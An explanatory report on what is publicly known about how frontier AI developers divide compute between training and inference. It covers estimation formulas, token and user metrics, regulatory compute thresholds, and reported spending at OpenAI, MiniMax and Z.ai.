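# What Is Publicly Known About AI Inference Compute and Usage

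## What is counted: training, inference, tokens and users

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a page of code. The companies that develop the leading models use computing power ("compute") both for inference and for making the models. They mostly don't disclose how much compute goes to each or how much text the models process, and they often don't disclose how many people use the models.

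Total computing capacity is the easiest of these figures to find, especially for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI has reported its capacity in electric power, at roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates trends in AI, pointed out in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that no other frontier developer has directly disclosed such a series. Estimates exist for the others, but some are very loose. Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025, for example, could be equivalent to anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. How developers divide their capacity between uses, such as training and inference, rarely becomes public. Token totals and user counts become public when a company chooses to announce them.

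### Building a model and running it

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word in English. To train the model, a developer starts with random parameters and runs text through it. This forward pass produces a prediction, which the software compares with the actual next token. A backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training, on more carefully chosen material, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

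After training, the parameters stay fixed, and running the model requires only forward passes. The model processes a user's question, produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next token, until the answer is complete.

The final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. Research and development compute includes that run, along with small experiments, failed runs, data generation and models the company never releases. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, so a figure for the final run alone leaves out most of the compute used to develop a model.

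Serving is inference for outside users, whether or not they pay. Internal inference is what a developer runs for its own work, such as coding agents, research assistants and the generation of training data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track compute in seven categories: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. It recommends tracking the two kinds of inference separately because a shift towards internal inference could mean that AI systems are taking over AI research, while growth in serving may only mean more customers.

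When a cloud company sells access to an AI developer's models, the compute used to serve them may or may not be counted as the developer's. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, and estimates that this choice may change its figures by around 10 to 25%.

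Training and inference are harder to separate within training itself. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practice. For example, a developer might have a model write sixteen answers to a maths problem, check them with a program, and then adjust the model's parameters to make answers like the correct ones more likely. Writing the answers is technically inference, since the model generates them one token at a time through forward passes, while adjusting the parameters is training. Since the answers exist only to change the parameters, it seems reasonable to count both steps as training compute. But if the developer saves the answers and trains a different model on them a month later, writing them looks like internal inference that generated some training data, although the computers did exactly the same work. Two companies with identical operations could therefore divide their compute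 differently in their reports without either being dishonest. Chan and colleagues concede that inconsistent categories would limit comparisons under their proposal.

### Two rules of thumb

Outsiders who estimate compute lean on two formulas from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues. Write N for the number of active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing a given token. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N can be much smaller than the advertised size.) Then, in arithmetic operations:

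- training compute ≈ 6 × N × the number of training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token processed

The forward pass requires about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass requires roughly twice as many, or four, which brings the total for training to about six. Processing a token therefore takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, a ratio Epoch AI uses in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

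Meta's openly released Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens by the first rule. Inference takes about 810 billion operations per token, so total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed about 47 trillion tokens. That is three times the number of training tokens, and the multiple is the same for a model of any size because N cancels.

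By the same rules, if a developer trains once on every practice answer the model writes, each token takes 2N operations to write and 6N to learn from, so a quarter of the compute is technically inference. If the developer trains on only four of every sixteen answers, the inference share rises to 57%. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning could therefore shift a large amount of compute between training and inference by relabelling it.

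What do the rules leave out? One omission is the length of the text. As a model processes each token it also refers back to the tokens before it, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the fuller cost of a forward pass as

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the layers are the successive stages of the model, the context length is the number of tokens it has in view and the width is how many numbers represent each token inside it. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the second term because their models were wide and their texts short. For a model of the usual proportions with a width of 10,000, a context of 12,000 tokens adds a tenth to the cost per token, and a context of 120,000 tokens doubles it. Some newer designs shrink this term. Still, anyone who applies 2N to a coding agent that carries a whole software project in its context may undercount badly.

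A smaller omission is the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can produce. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes a term for it, which matters less as models grow. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factors of 2 and 6 and includes explicit terms for both context and vocabulary, so the old rules still work as a base for fuller formulas.

The larger gap is between the operations counted and the hardware used. The 6N rule for training and the 2N rule for inference both count theoretical arithmetic. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) is typical in reporting training compute from the 6N formula rather than from measured chip time. Real chips reach only part of their peak speed, a share called utilisation. Generating text lowers utilisation because each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must fetch the parameters from memory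 again at every step and often waits for them. Serving many users at once shares each fetch among them, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The 2N rule therefore tends to understate how much hardware inference ties up relative to training.

### Kinds of token, and users

Input tokens are what the model receives, such as the question, attached documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are what it generates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens while working towards an answer, and developers often hide these from users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a scorecard of what developers disclose, assesses whether each company lets users see them. Cached tokens are input tokens that the system has already processed and whose stored results it reuses, which takes much less computation than processing them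 again.

A small hypothetical example shows how much this matters. A programmer gives a model 50,000 tokens of code and a question. The model writes 4,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token reply. The programmer then asks a 100-token follow-up, and the system sends the model the code (now cached), the first reply and the new question. The model again writes 4,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token reply.

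In this exchange, the programmer sees 1,000 tokens of output, the model generates 9,000, and the system processes 59,600 excluding cached tokens, or 109,600 including them. A company could report any of these figures as the number of tokens in the exchange. A total that does not specify which kinds of tokens it includes is therefore uncertain by a factor far larger than most of the growth rates people try to infer from it.

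User counts are similarly loose. A user may be anyone who opened the product in the past day, week or month, and the monthly count is always the largest. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone whose agents run all night. A business that builds a model into its own software may count as one customer, even if millions of people use that software. User counts measure reach, and estimating compute from them requires a further assumption about tokens per person.

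### Five measures of the same computers

People quote compute in operations, chips, electric power, money or tokens, often as though these were interchangeable.

Operations measure the arithmetic itself. Chip counts measure the equipment, and since chips differ, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the Nvidia H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion reflects peak speed, not how much the chips are actually used. Electric power measures the size of the installation, and a figure in gigawatts may or may not include cooling and other losses in the building. Spending measures what the developer paid, which depends on its contracts as much as on its machines. Tokens measure the output.

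A "share of compute" can differ depending on which of these measures is used. For example, a developer might train on 100 megawatts of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and serve users from 100 megawatts of older H100s. Epoch AI's documentation lists power per chip as 2,090 watts for the GB200 and 1,453 watts for the H100, and rates a GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents. The other assumptions are illustrative: a GB200 rents for $4 an hour and an H100 for $2, utilisation is 40% in training and 20% in serving, and the models being trained and served each have 100 billion active parameters.

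| Measure | Training | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, one by one | 47,800 | 68,800 | 59% |
| Electric power | 100 MW | 100 MW | 50% |
| Tokens per second | 160 million | 136 million | 46% |
| Rent per hour | $191,000 | $138,000 | 42% |
| H100-equivalents | 121,000 | 68,800 | 36% |
| Operations per second | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 22% |

Serving therefore takes either 59% or 22% of this developer's compute, depending on what is counted, and both figures are correct. The gap depends on the assumptions, and most of it would disappear if the developer used the same chips for everything. Real fleets mix different chips, however, and real comparisons also vary with the measure used. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its electric power capacity at the end of that year was about 75% of OpenAI's, based on a figure from a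 memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons, including cheaper chips at Anthropic and growth late in the year, which would raise year-end capacity more than spending over the full twelve months.

### Training used to leave a paper trail

For years outsiders could estimate a model's training compute from its research paper by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Chan and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models,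 so outsiders lack the figures for this estimate.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies were disclosing less. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources that go into a model. Some of the fall came from a harder test, in which 55 of the 100 indicators were new, and from fewer companies agreeing to submit reports. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the higher scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

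Estimators have resorted to weaker methods of working out training compute. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the training run, when someone has revealed those figures, or they infer compute from a model's scores on standard tests. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It chose not to use the method for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because such models score higher partly by using more compute on each answer. The lack of data on inference therefore makes training compute harder to estimate too.

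Research papers have never documented inference compute the way they have documented training compute. Two numbers describe a finished training run well enough, but total inference compute is 2N times the number of tokens customers have sent and received so far, and no research paper contains that token count. The scorecard by Wan and colleagues covers the amount of usage, the compute needed for one specified task and the allocation of compute among the teams that build and release a model, but none of its 100 indicators covers a company's total inference compute. Open release does not help much. Anyone can look up N for Llama 3.1-405B, but anyone with enough chips can also run it, so even Meta cannot know how many tokens the model has processed.

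## Why the division between training and inference matters

A developer can get better answers from a model by training it more or by using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI predicted from this tradeoff that developers should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference. The prediction is not accurate to within a few percentage points, so it cannot replace the missing data on how developers actually divide their compute. Several questions about regulation and the pace of AI development depend on those figures.

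### The case for comparable spending

Developers can trade training compute against inference compute. They can train a small model on far more text than its size would normally justify, which takes more compute at the start but less for every later answer. Or they can train less, have the model write many answers to each question, and keep the best one. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) reviews such techniques and offers the rule of thumb that each one cuts either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

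Epoch AI's rounded estimate is that using ten times more compute for training lets a developer use ten times less for inference without lowering the quality of answers. A developer that would have used 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could instead use 10 on each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. Shifting more compute to training would raise the total again, and at 100 units of training and 1 of inference it would be back to 101.

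More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α with no loss of quality. Write T for training compute and I for inference compute. A small step in this direction adds an amount proportional to βT and saves an amount proportional to αI. The total is lowest where these cancel:

βT = αI, so training's share of the total is α / (α + β)

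If ten times as much training compute reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of 100, then β is 1, α is 2, and training should take two-thirds of the total compute. For training or inference to take ten times as much compute as the other, α would have to be ten times β or a tenth of it.

Known techniques allow much less lopsided trades. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the widest trade for each. Training a smaller model for longer adds up to 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to training compute and saves 0.7 on inference, which in Epoch AI's formula gives inference 63% of the total. Repeated sampling, where answers are easy to check, saves 3 orders of magnitude on training and adds 6 to inference, which gives inference 33%. The other techniques with estimates fall between these two shares. These shares use the average rate over the whole range of each trade, while the formula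 strictly needs the rate at a developer's current position.

Epoch AI also checked the prediction against OpenAI's reported output. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year. Models of that period were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training takes three times as much compute per token as inference. The ratio of a year's inference compute to training compute was therefore about 36 / (3 × 10), or 1.2.

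That result is less impressive than it looks, because the ratio depends heavily on the token count. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) quotes Altman's figure as 100 billion words, or about 133 billion tokens, which would raise the ratio to 1.6. The figure also covered only output tokens. If the models processed an equal number of input tokens, as Dean assumes, the ratio is 3.2. Dean estimates that OpenAI averaged about 2 trillion tokens a day in 2024, including inputs, which would make the ratio 24. None of these ratios measures OpenAI's actual compute use, because the calculation, which Epoch AI itself calls naive, compares a year of inference with a single training run and treats all the models as the same size.

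Epoch AI also acknowledges that the argument assumes developers know in advance how much demand a model will meet and can shift compute freely between training and inference. The argument ignores how memory speed limits inference and how the price of compute falls over time. Epoch AI thinks the argument is most likely to fail because a developer could use every known method of making inference cheaper and still use more compute on inference than on training.

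The argument balances one model's training against the same model's lifetime of use, but company accounts cover calendar years, so growth skews the split they show. If a company trains each model in one year, serves it in the next, uses equal compute for both, and triples its compute every year, then in any given year it uses three times as much compute to train the next model as to serve the current one. Its accounts therefore show 75% for training, even though each model uses as much compute for inference as for training. The argument also leaves out experiments and abandoned runs.

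Older figures are consistent with a rough balance between training and inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and a 65% share that Meta reported for a language model in 2022. The paper nevertheless argues that inference often far outweighs training for frontier language models. It calculates that 137 million queries to BLOOM, an openly released model, would produce as much emissions as training it did, and notes that large services handle billions of queries a day. But this compares the traffic of the largest services with the training of a model that few people used, and those services run models that took much more compute to train.

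### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models became widespread after Villalobos and Atkinson's review, and they use far more compute for each answer. Does inference compute still trade off against training compute at a similar rate for these models?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this on public benchmark results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the better-trained models. The paper gives this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2. Epoch AI's formula gives inference 42% of total compute using the paper's figure and 46% using the corrected one.

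Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute. If the better-trained models were three times larger, each of their tokens would take three times as much compute, and inference's share would be 60%. The data are also limited, because the training compute of most closed models is an estimate and the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics. Still, nothing here suggests that the balance between training and inference has shifted tenfold in either direction.

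Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into Epoch AI's argument, which treats training and inference as substitutes. Training a model to reason at length makes additional reasoning tokens more useful, so a developer that spends more on such training may want to spend more on inference too. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart in which scores rose with both training and inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. He also compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released at the same time and trained with about nine times the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench, another benchmark, the smaller model gained more.

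If a small model's score levels off below what a developer wants, more inference can't make up for the missing training, so the tradeoff in the formula doesn't exist. Epoch AI's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that training or inference outweighs the other a hundredfold, but it is too imprecise to tell whether a developer uses 30% or 70% of its compute for inference.

### Capability that training thresholds miss

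Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and California's law sets it at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the most suitable metric available because it correlates with capability and risk.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference could weaken that correlation. A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Trading four orders of magnitude of inference for three of training is close to the rate Ruiloba Portilla found, but it is uncertain whether the trade continues that far. Ord points out that OpenAI's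 o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, but he accepts that performance often plateaus. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year he examined, although the token budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time. He concludes that thresholds remain useful if they allow for some gain from inference.

Even a modest gain from inference matters for models near the EU's training compute threshold. On some benchmarks, reasoning models perform as well as non-reasoning models trained with ten times as much compute. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, puts the training compute of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. A tenfold gain would make it comparable to a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold.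 Caparelli Piochi instead compares DeepSeek-R1 with o1, whose reported performance it matched. This is weaker evidence because o1 also reasons at length, so the match doesn't isolate what inference contributed.

Knowing what share of a developer's compute goes to inference would not settle whether thresholds on training compute can still work. If one task in ten million received 100,000 times the usual compute, total inference would rise by only 1%, yet those few tasks could be the dangerous ones. Regulators would need to know the most inference compute that anyone can use on a single task, and whether performance is still improving at that point. If the extra inference never helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, regulators could keep the system and lower the threshold by a factor of ten.

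Regulators could instead test what models can do and ignore compute. Ord considers this option and notes that the AI Act already lets regulators designate a model based on its capabilities. But Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, which is compatible with testing those models afterwards. Test results also depend on inference compute. Caparelli Piochi points out that a test run at one inference budget can't show what a model will do when someone later deploys it with a larger one, and he proposes testing at the highest budget customers can use. A regulator that relied entirely on capability tests would still have to find out what that budget is.

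### How many copies can run

Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated the number of copies at "millions". Ord argues that inference scaling would reduce that number. If a model reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times more compute on each task, the chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, or the same number a hundred times more slowly. Such a model would then change the world less abruptly, and at first it might cost more to run than a human worker. This conclusion depends on how much compute is available for inference and how much each task needs. If the cost per task fell a hundredfold within a year, the delay in the model's impact would be short.

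An estimate of how many copies of a model can run means little without the speed of each copy. Dean works through an example with 1,000 hypothetical inference chips and a model of 10 trillion parameters. If each chip holds one instance of the model and serves 440 conversations at once, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each instance is spread over ten chips and serves only ten conversations, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The first arrangement produces nearly 15 times as many tokens in total.

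A count of all the chips may be enough to answer some questions. *Scaling inference*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that if two countries had the same stolen model, the one with more chips and power for inference might outcompete the other. In an emergency, a government could switch every suitable chip to inference, so the total would set the limit regardless of how companies had previously divided their compute.

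Each use's yearly share of compute could also be misleading if developers can move compute between uses within hours. Suppose serving takes 70% of a developer's chips for twelve busy hours a day and 30% for the other twelve, while experiments and data generation use the rest. Serving averages 50% over the year, but the developer needs 70% of its chips for customers during the busy hours.

The objection is sound for work that comes in small pieces but much less convincing for large training runs. Chan and colleagues note that pre-training takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. Ord explains that training also benefits from having the chips in one data centre, whereas developers can spread inference over many sites. Dean estimates that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 but had only about 100,000 in a single cluster, and he doubts that the company could have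 joined its sites for a larger run. A training cluster can therefore switch to serving much more easily than scattered serving chips can join a training run. Epoch AI assumes that developers can switch flexibly but does not measure how quickly they do so in practice.

A yearly share is therefore a poor guide to how many copies could run if everything else stopped, and the total number of chips is a better guide. An analyst needs the division between training and inference, preferably at peak hours, to work out how many copies could run without cutting off customers or delaying the next model.

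### Inference inside the company

Chan and colleagues want companies to watch for a shift from serving towards internal inference as the sign of automated AI research. They accept that this sign could mislead, because more efficient models can do the same research with less compute, and market conditions can also change the amount of serving.

Dean's forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027, shows what the signal might look like. He assumed that the leading company would divide its compute as follows.

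| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast", but it is still useful for seeing which numbers would reveal automation. In his scenario, running AI systems takes only 6% of compute even when they do almost all the research. Dean's reason is that research labour has become abundant while compute for experiments is scarce, so the company uses its additional capacity for experiments. Someone who tracked only the share of compute used to run AI researchers might miss the automation.

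Comparing that share with the share for customers would detect it. In 2024 the compute for AI researchers is about 3% of the compute for customers, and by the end of 2027 it is 46%. But part of that rise comes from the falling share for customers, and a company could cause a similar fall by delaying a release. A rise in the ratio would be much stronger evidence of automation if the absolute amount of internal inference had also grown, along with spending on experiments.

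A different kind of internal inference could matter just as much. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer uses heavy inference to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It began with a randomly initialised network, which played 25,000 games against itself while a search procedure ran it thousands of times to look ahead. Training then brought the moves the network chose without search closer to those the search had chosen, and the cycle began again. The final network played at a professional level without search.

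Ord stresses that nobody had yet seen a developer use this process successfully on language models, and that it might stall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe it either, but he found conditions that would favour it. Developers have been training models that are small for their training compute, and the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year. If the process did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders noticing, since the AI Act's oversight of such models begins only when a company puts them on the EU market. In a table like Dean's, the evidence would appear in the line for generating training data. An unexplained jump in that line from 20% to 50% would warrant questions, even if the line for AI researchers had not changed.

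### How large the next training run can be

Compute that serves customers isn't available for training, so forecasts of training runs need an assumption about how much customers will use. Dean estimates the compute available for a training run by multiplying the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share of them and by the share of that company's compute that goes to training runs. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, he uses a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, a company share of 9% and a training share of 40%, which comes to 648,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, these would perform roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations over about eight months.

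The estimate of customer use behind this is fragile. Dean assumes that OpenAI used about 75,000 H100s to serve customers in 2024 and achieved 10% utilisation, which yields his 2 trillion tokens a day. To check the result, he takes Altman's figure, triples it by the middle of the year, then quadruples it for the arrival of reasoning models. Neither multiplier comes from a published token count. If utilisation was 20%, half as many chips could have served the same traffic, and about 15% of the company's compute would have been free for other uses.

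Such an error could halve the size of the run, for example if customers used so much compute that the training share fell from 40% to 20%. But Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so it could manage the original run about seven months later. To delay a run of that size by two years, the training share would have to fall below 4%. For a forecast that looks several years ahead, growth in the total number of chips therefore matters more than the division, and total chip counts may well be enough. The division does matter for predicting whether a particular model will arrive this year or next.

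Research experiments may be a larger source of error than customer use. Dean gives them only 4% of compute in 2024, whereas Epoch AI has estimated that research and experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Some of the difference may come from what each counts as an experiment, but if Epoch AI is closer to the truth, final training runs used much less compute than Dean assumed.

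Customers also pay for the capacity they use. Dean projects that the leading company's revenue will grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, while its annual compute bill grows from $6 billion to $100 billion. A company that uses more of its chips to serve customers this year has fewer for training, but the revenue may let it afford a larger training run later. To estimate the net effect, a forecaster would need to know both how much compute serving takes and how much revenue each unit of that compute brings in.

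## Reported spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

The first usable evidence on how a frontier developer divides its compute came from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. The Information and The New York Times reported the compute costs in them. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, amortised (spread in the accounts) over "multiple years".

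Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over two years, so it counted a $1 billion charge as $2 billion of spending in 2024. It then combined training and research, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. This gives about $5 billion for research and development and, after rounding, $2 billion for inference. OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover practically all the compute it used.

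On these figures, research and development took about 74% of spending. Changing the amortisation assumption has a modest effect, giving a share of 69% with no adjustment and 77% with a three-year schedule.

A larger uncertainty is how much Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot. The $1.8 billion presumably excludes this spending. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's serving costs were significant but probably smaller than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue. If the two companies' serving costs were equal, research and development would fall to 58% of the combined total. The figures are therefore a better guide to OpenAI's spending than to how much compute its models used.

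The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. With that revenue and about $6 billion in compute costs, OpenAI would have lost a lot of money, as it reportedly did. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would imply a margin of about 50%, which is plausible. These checks could catch a large error in the totals, but they are little help in determining whether OpenAI classified a given cost as training, research or inference.

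### Did OpenAI divide its compute evenly in 2025?

Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. It also described OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for compute in 2026 as roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of $16 billion to $17 billion.

Press reports allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's training and inference spending in 2025. During that year The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training, about $2 billion more than it had budgeted. Babu and Rooprai of Reuters later cited a report in The Information that OpenAI's inference expenses had increased fourfold in 2025. Applying that increase to an earlier projection of $1.8 billion gives $7.2 billion for inference and a total of about $16 billion, with 56% for training. But this multiplies a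 growth rate from one leak by a projection from another, and the $9 billion may not include research compute, which OpenAI had listed separately the year before.

Better evidence became available in June 2026, when the independent journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited financial statements in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. His account of the leak is the most useful because he saw the documents and listed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft line by line.

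| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Of which to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

The 2024 column is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. The estimated $1.8 billion for inference fits within the $2.65 billion cost of revenue, and the estimated $5 billion for research compute fits within the $7.81 billion research line, which also includes researchers' pay. If that audited line records spending in the year it occurred, OpenAI can't have been spreading the cost of research compute over five years or more, because the implied total would exceed the line.

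The 2025 figures agree more closely on the total than on how it was divided. No line in the statements covers only compute. The closest is the payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier. Payments to Microsoft for research and development and for cost of revenue add up to $16.6 billion, very near the total implied by Epoch AI's comparison, but 64% of that was for research and development. Zitron interprets the research and development payments as most likely covering training.

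For spending to have been split evenly between serving and research and development, OpenAI would have had to spend $10.59 billion on serving, the amount it paid Microsoft for research and development. Cost of revenue covers at most $7.5 billion of that, so another $3.1 billion would have to be elsewhere in the accounts. It could plausibly be the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, because cost of revenue covers paying customers and a company might treat free use as marketing. But OpenAI paid Microsoft only $0.53 billion under sales and marketing, so most of the $3.1 billion would have to have gone to other cloud companies.

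Serving may also have taken less than these figures suggest. Some of Microsoft's cost-of-revenue payments may have been a share of OpenAI's sales rather than rent for chips. OpenAI also rented from other suppliers, so it probably had research compute beyond what it bought from Microsoft. The statements fit a split of about 60% for research and development and 40% for serving better than an even one, though "roughly evenly" could describe either.

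The statements also show serving costs growing slightly faster than research costs, which is consistent with Epoch AI's account. Cost of revenue rose 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, while research and development rose 2.5-fold. Research and development includes pay and other costs, so compute spending may have shifted more toward serving than these totals show.

These reports use different definitions. According to Babu and Rooprai, OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after certain costs, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The Decoder reports that the 2025 target was 46%. Applied to audited revenue, the 40% and 33% margins imply costs of $2.2 billion in 2024 and $8.8 billion in 2025, which is the reported fourfold rise. In the audited statements, however, the margin after cost of revenue rose from 28% to 43%. The adjusted costs are lower than the audited ones in 2024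 and higher in 2025, so OpenAI must have both added and removed items to calculate them. If $8.8 billion is the better figure for serving costs, the research and development share of 2025 compute drops to about 55%.

The notes that define each line are not public, so readers can't tell what OpenAI counts as research. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), people familiar with the matter confirmed the audited figures to the Financial Times, which is good evidence that the numbers are genuine. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, analysts writing as capefearadvisors class the statements as "reported, not filed", unlike the documents companies must file with a regulator before selling shares.

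### How little goes to final training runs

Two smaller Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did submit such documents. They listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. Because they also publish most of their models, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) could estimate the cost of their final training runs and compare it with that spending. The paper sets the results beside Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

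| Company | Spending period | Models released | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay to develop a model months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released one quarter later. The lag is a rough guess, and it matters when budgets grow quickly. If a company's research spending triples every year, moving the spending window by one quarter in either direction would change a share of 10% to about 8% or 13%.

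To convert operations into dollars, they used

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is that of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. They used a higher speed for MiniMax-M2, which the company trained at 8-bit precision. They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. It would cost $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00.

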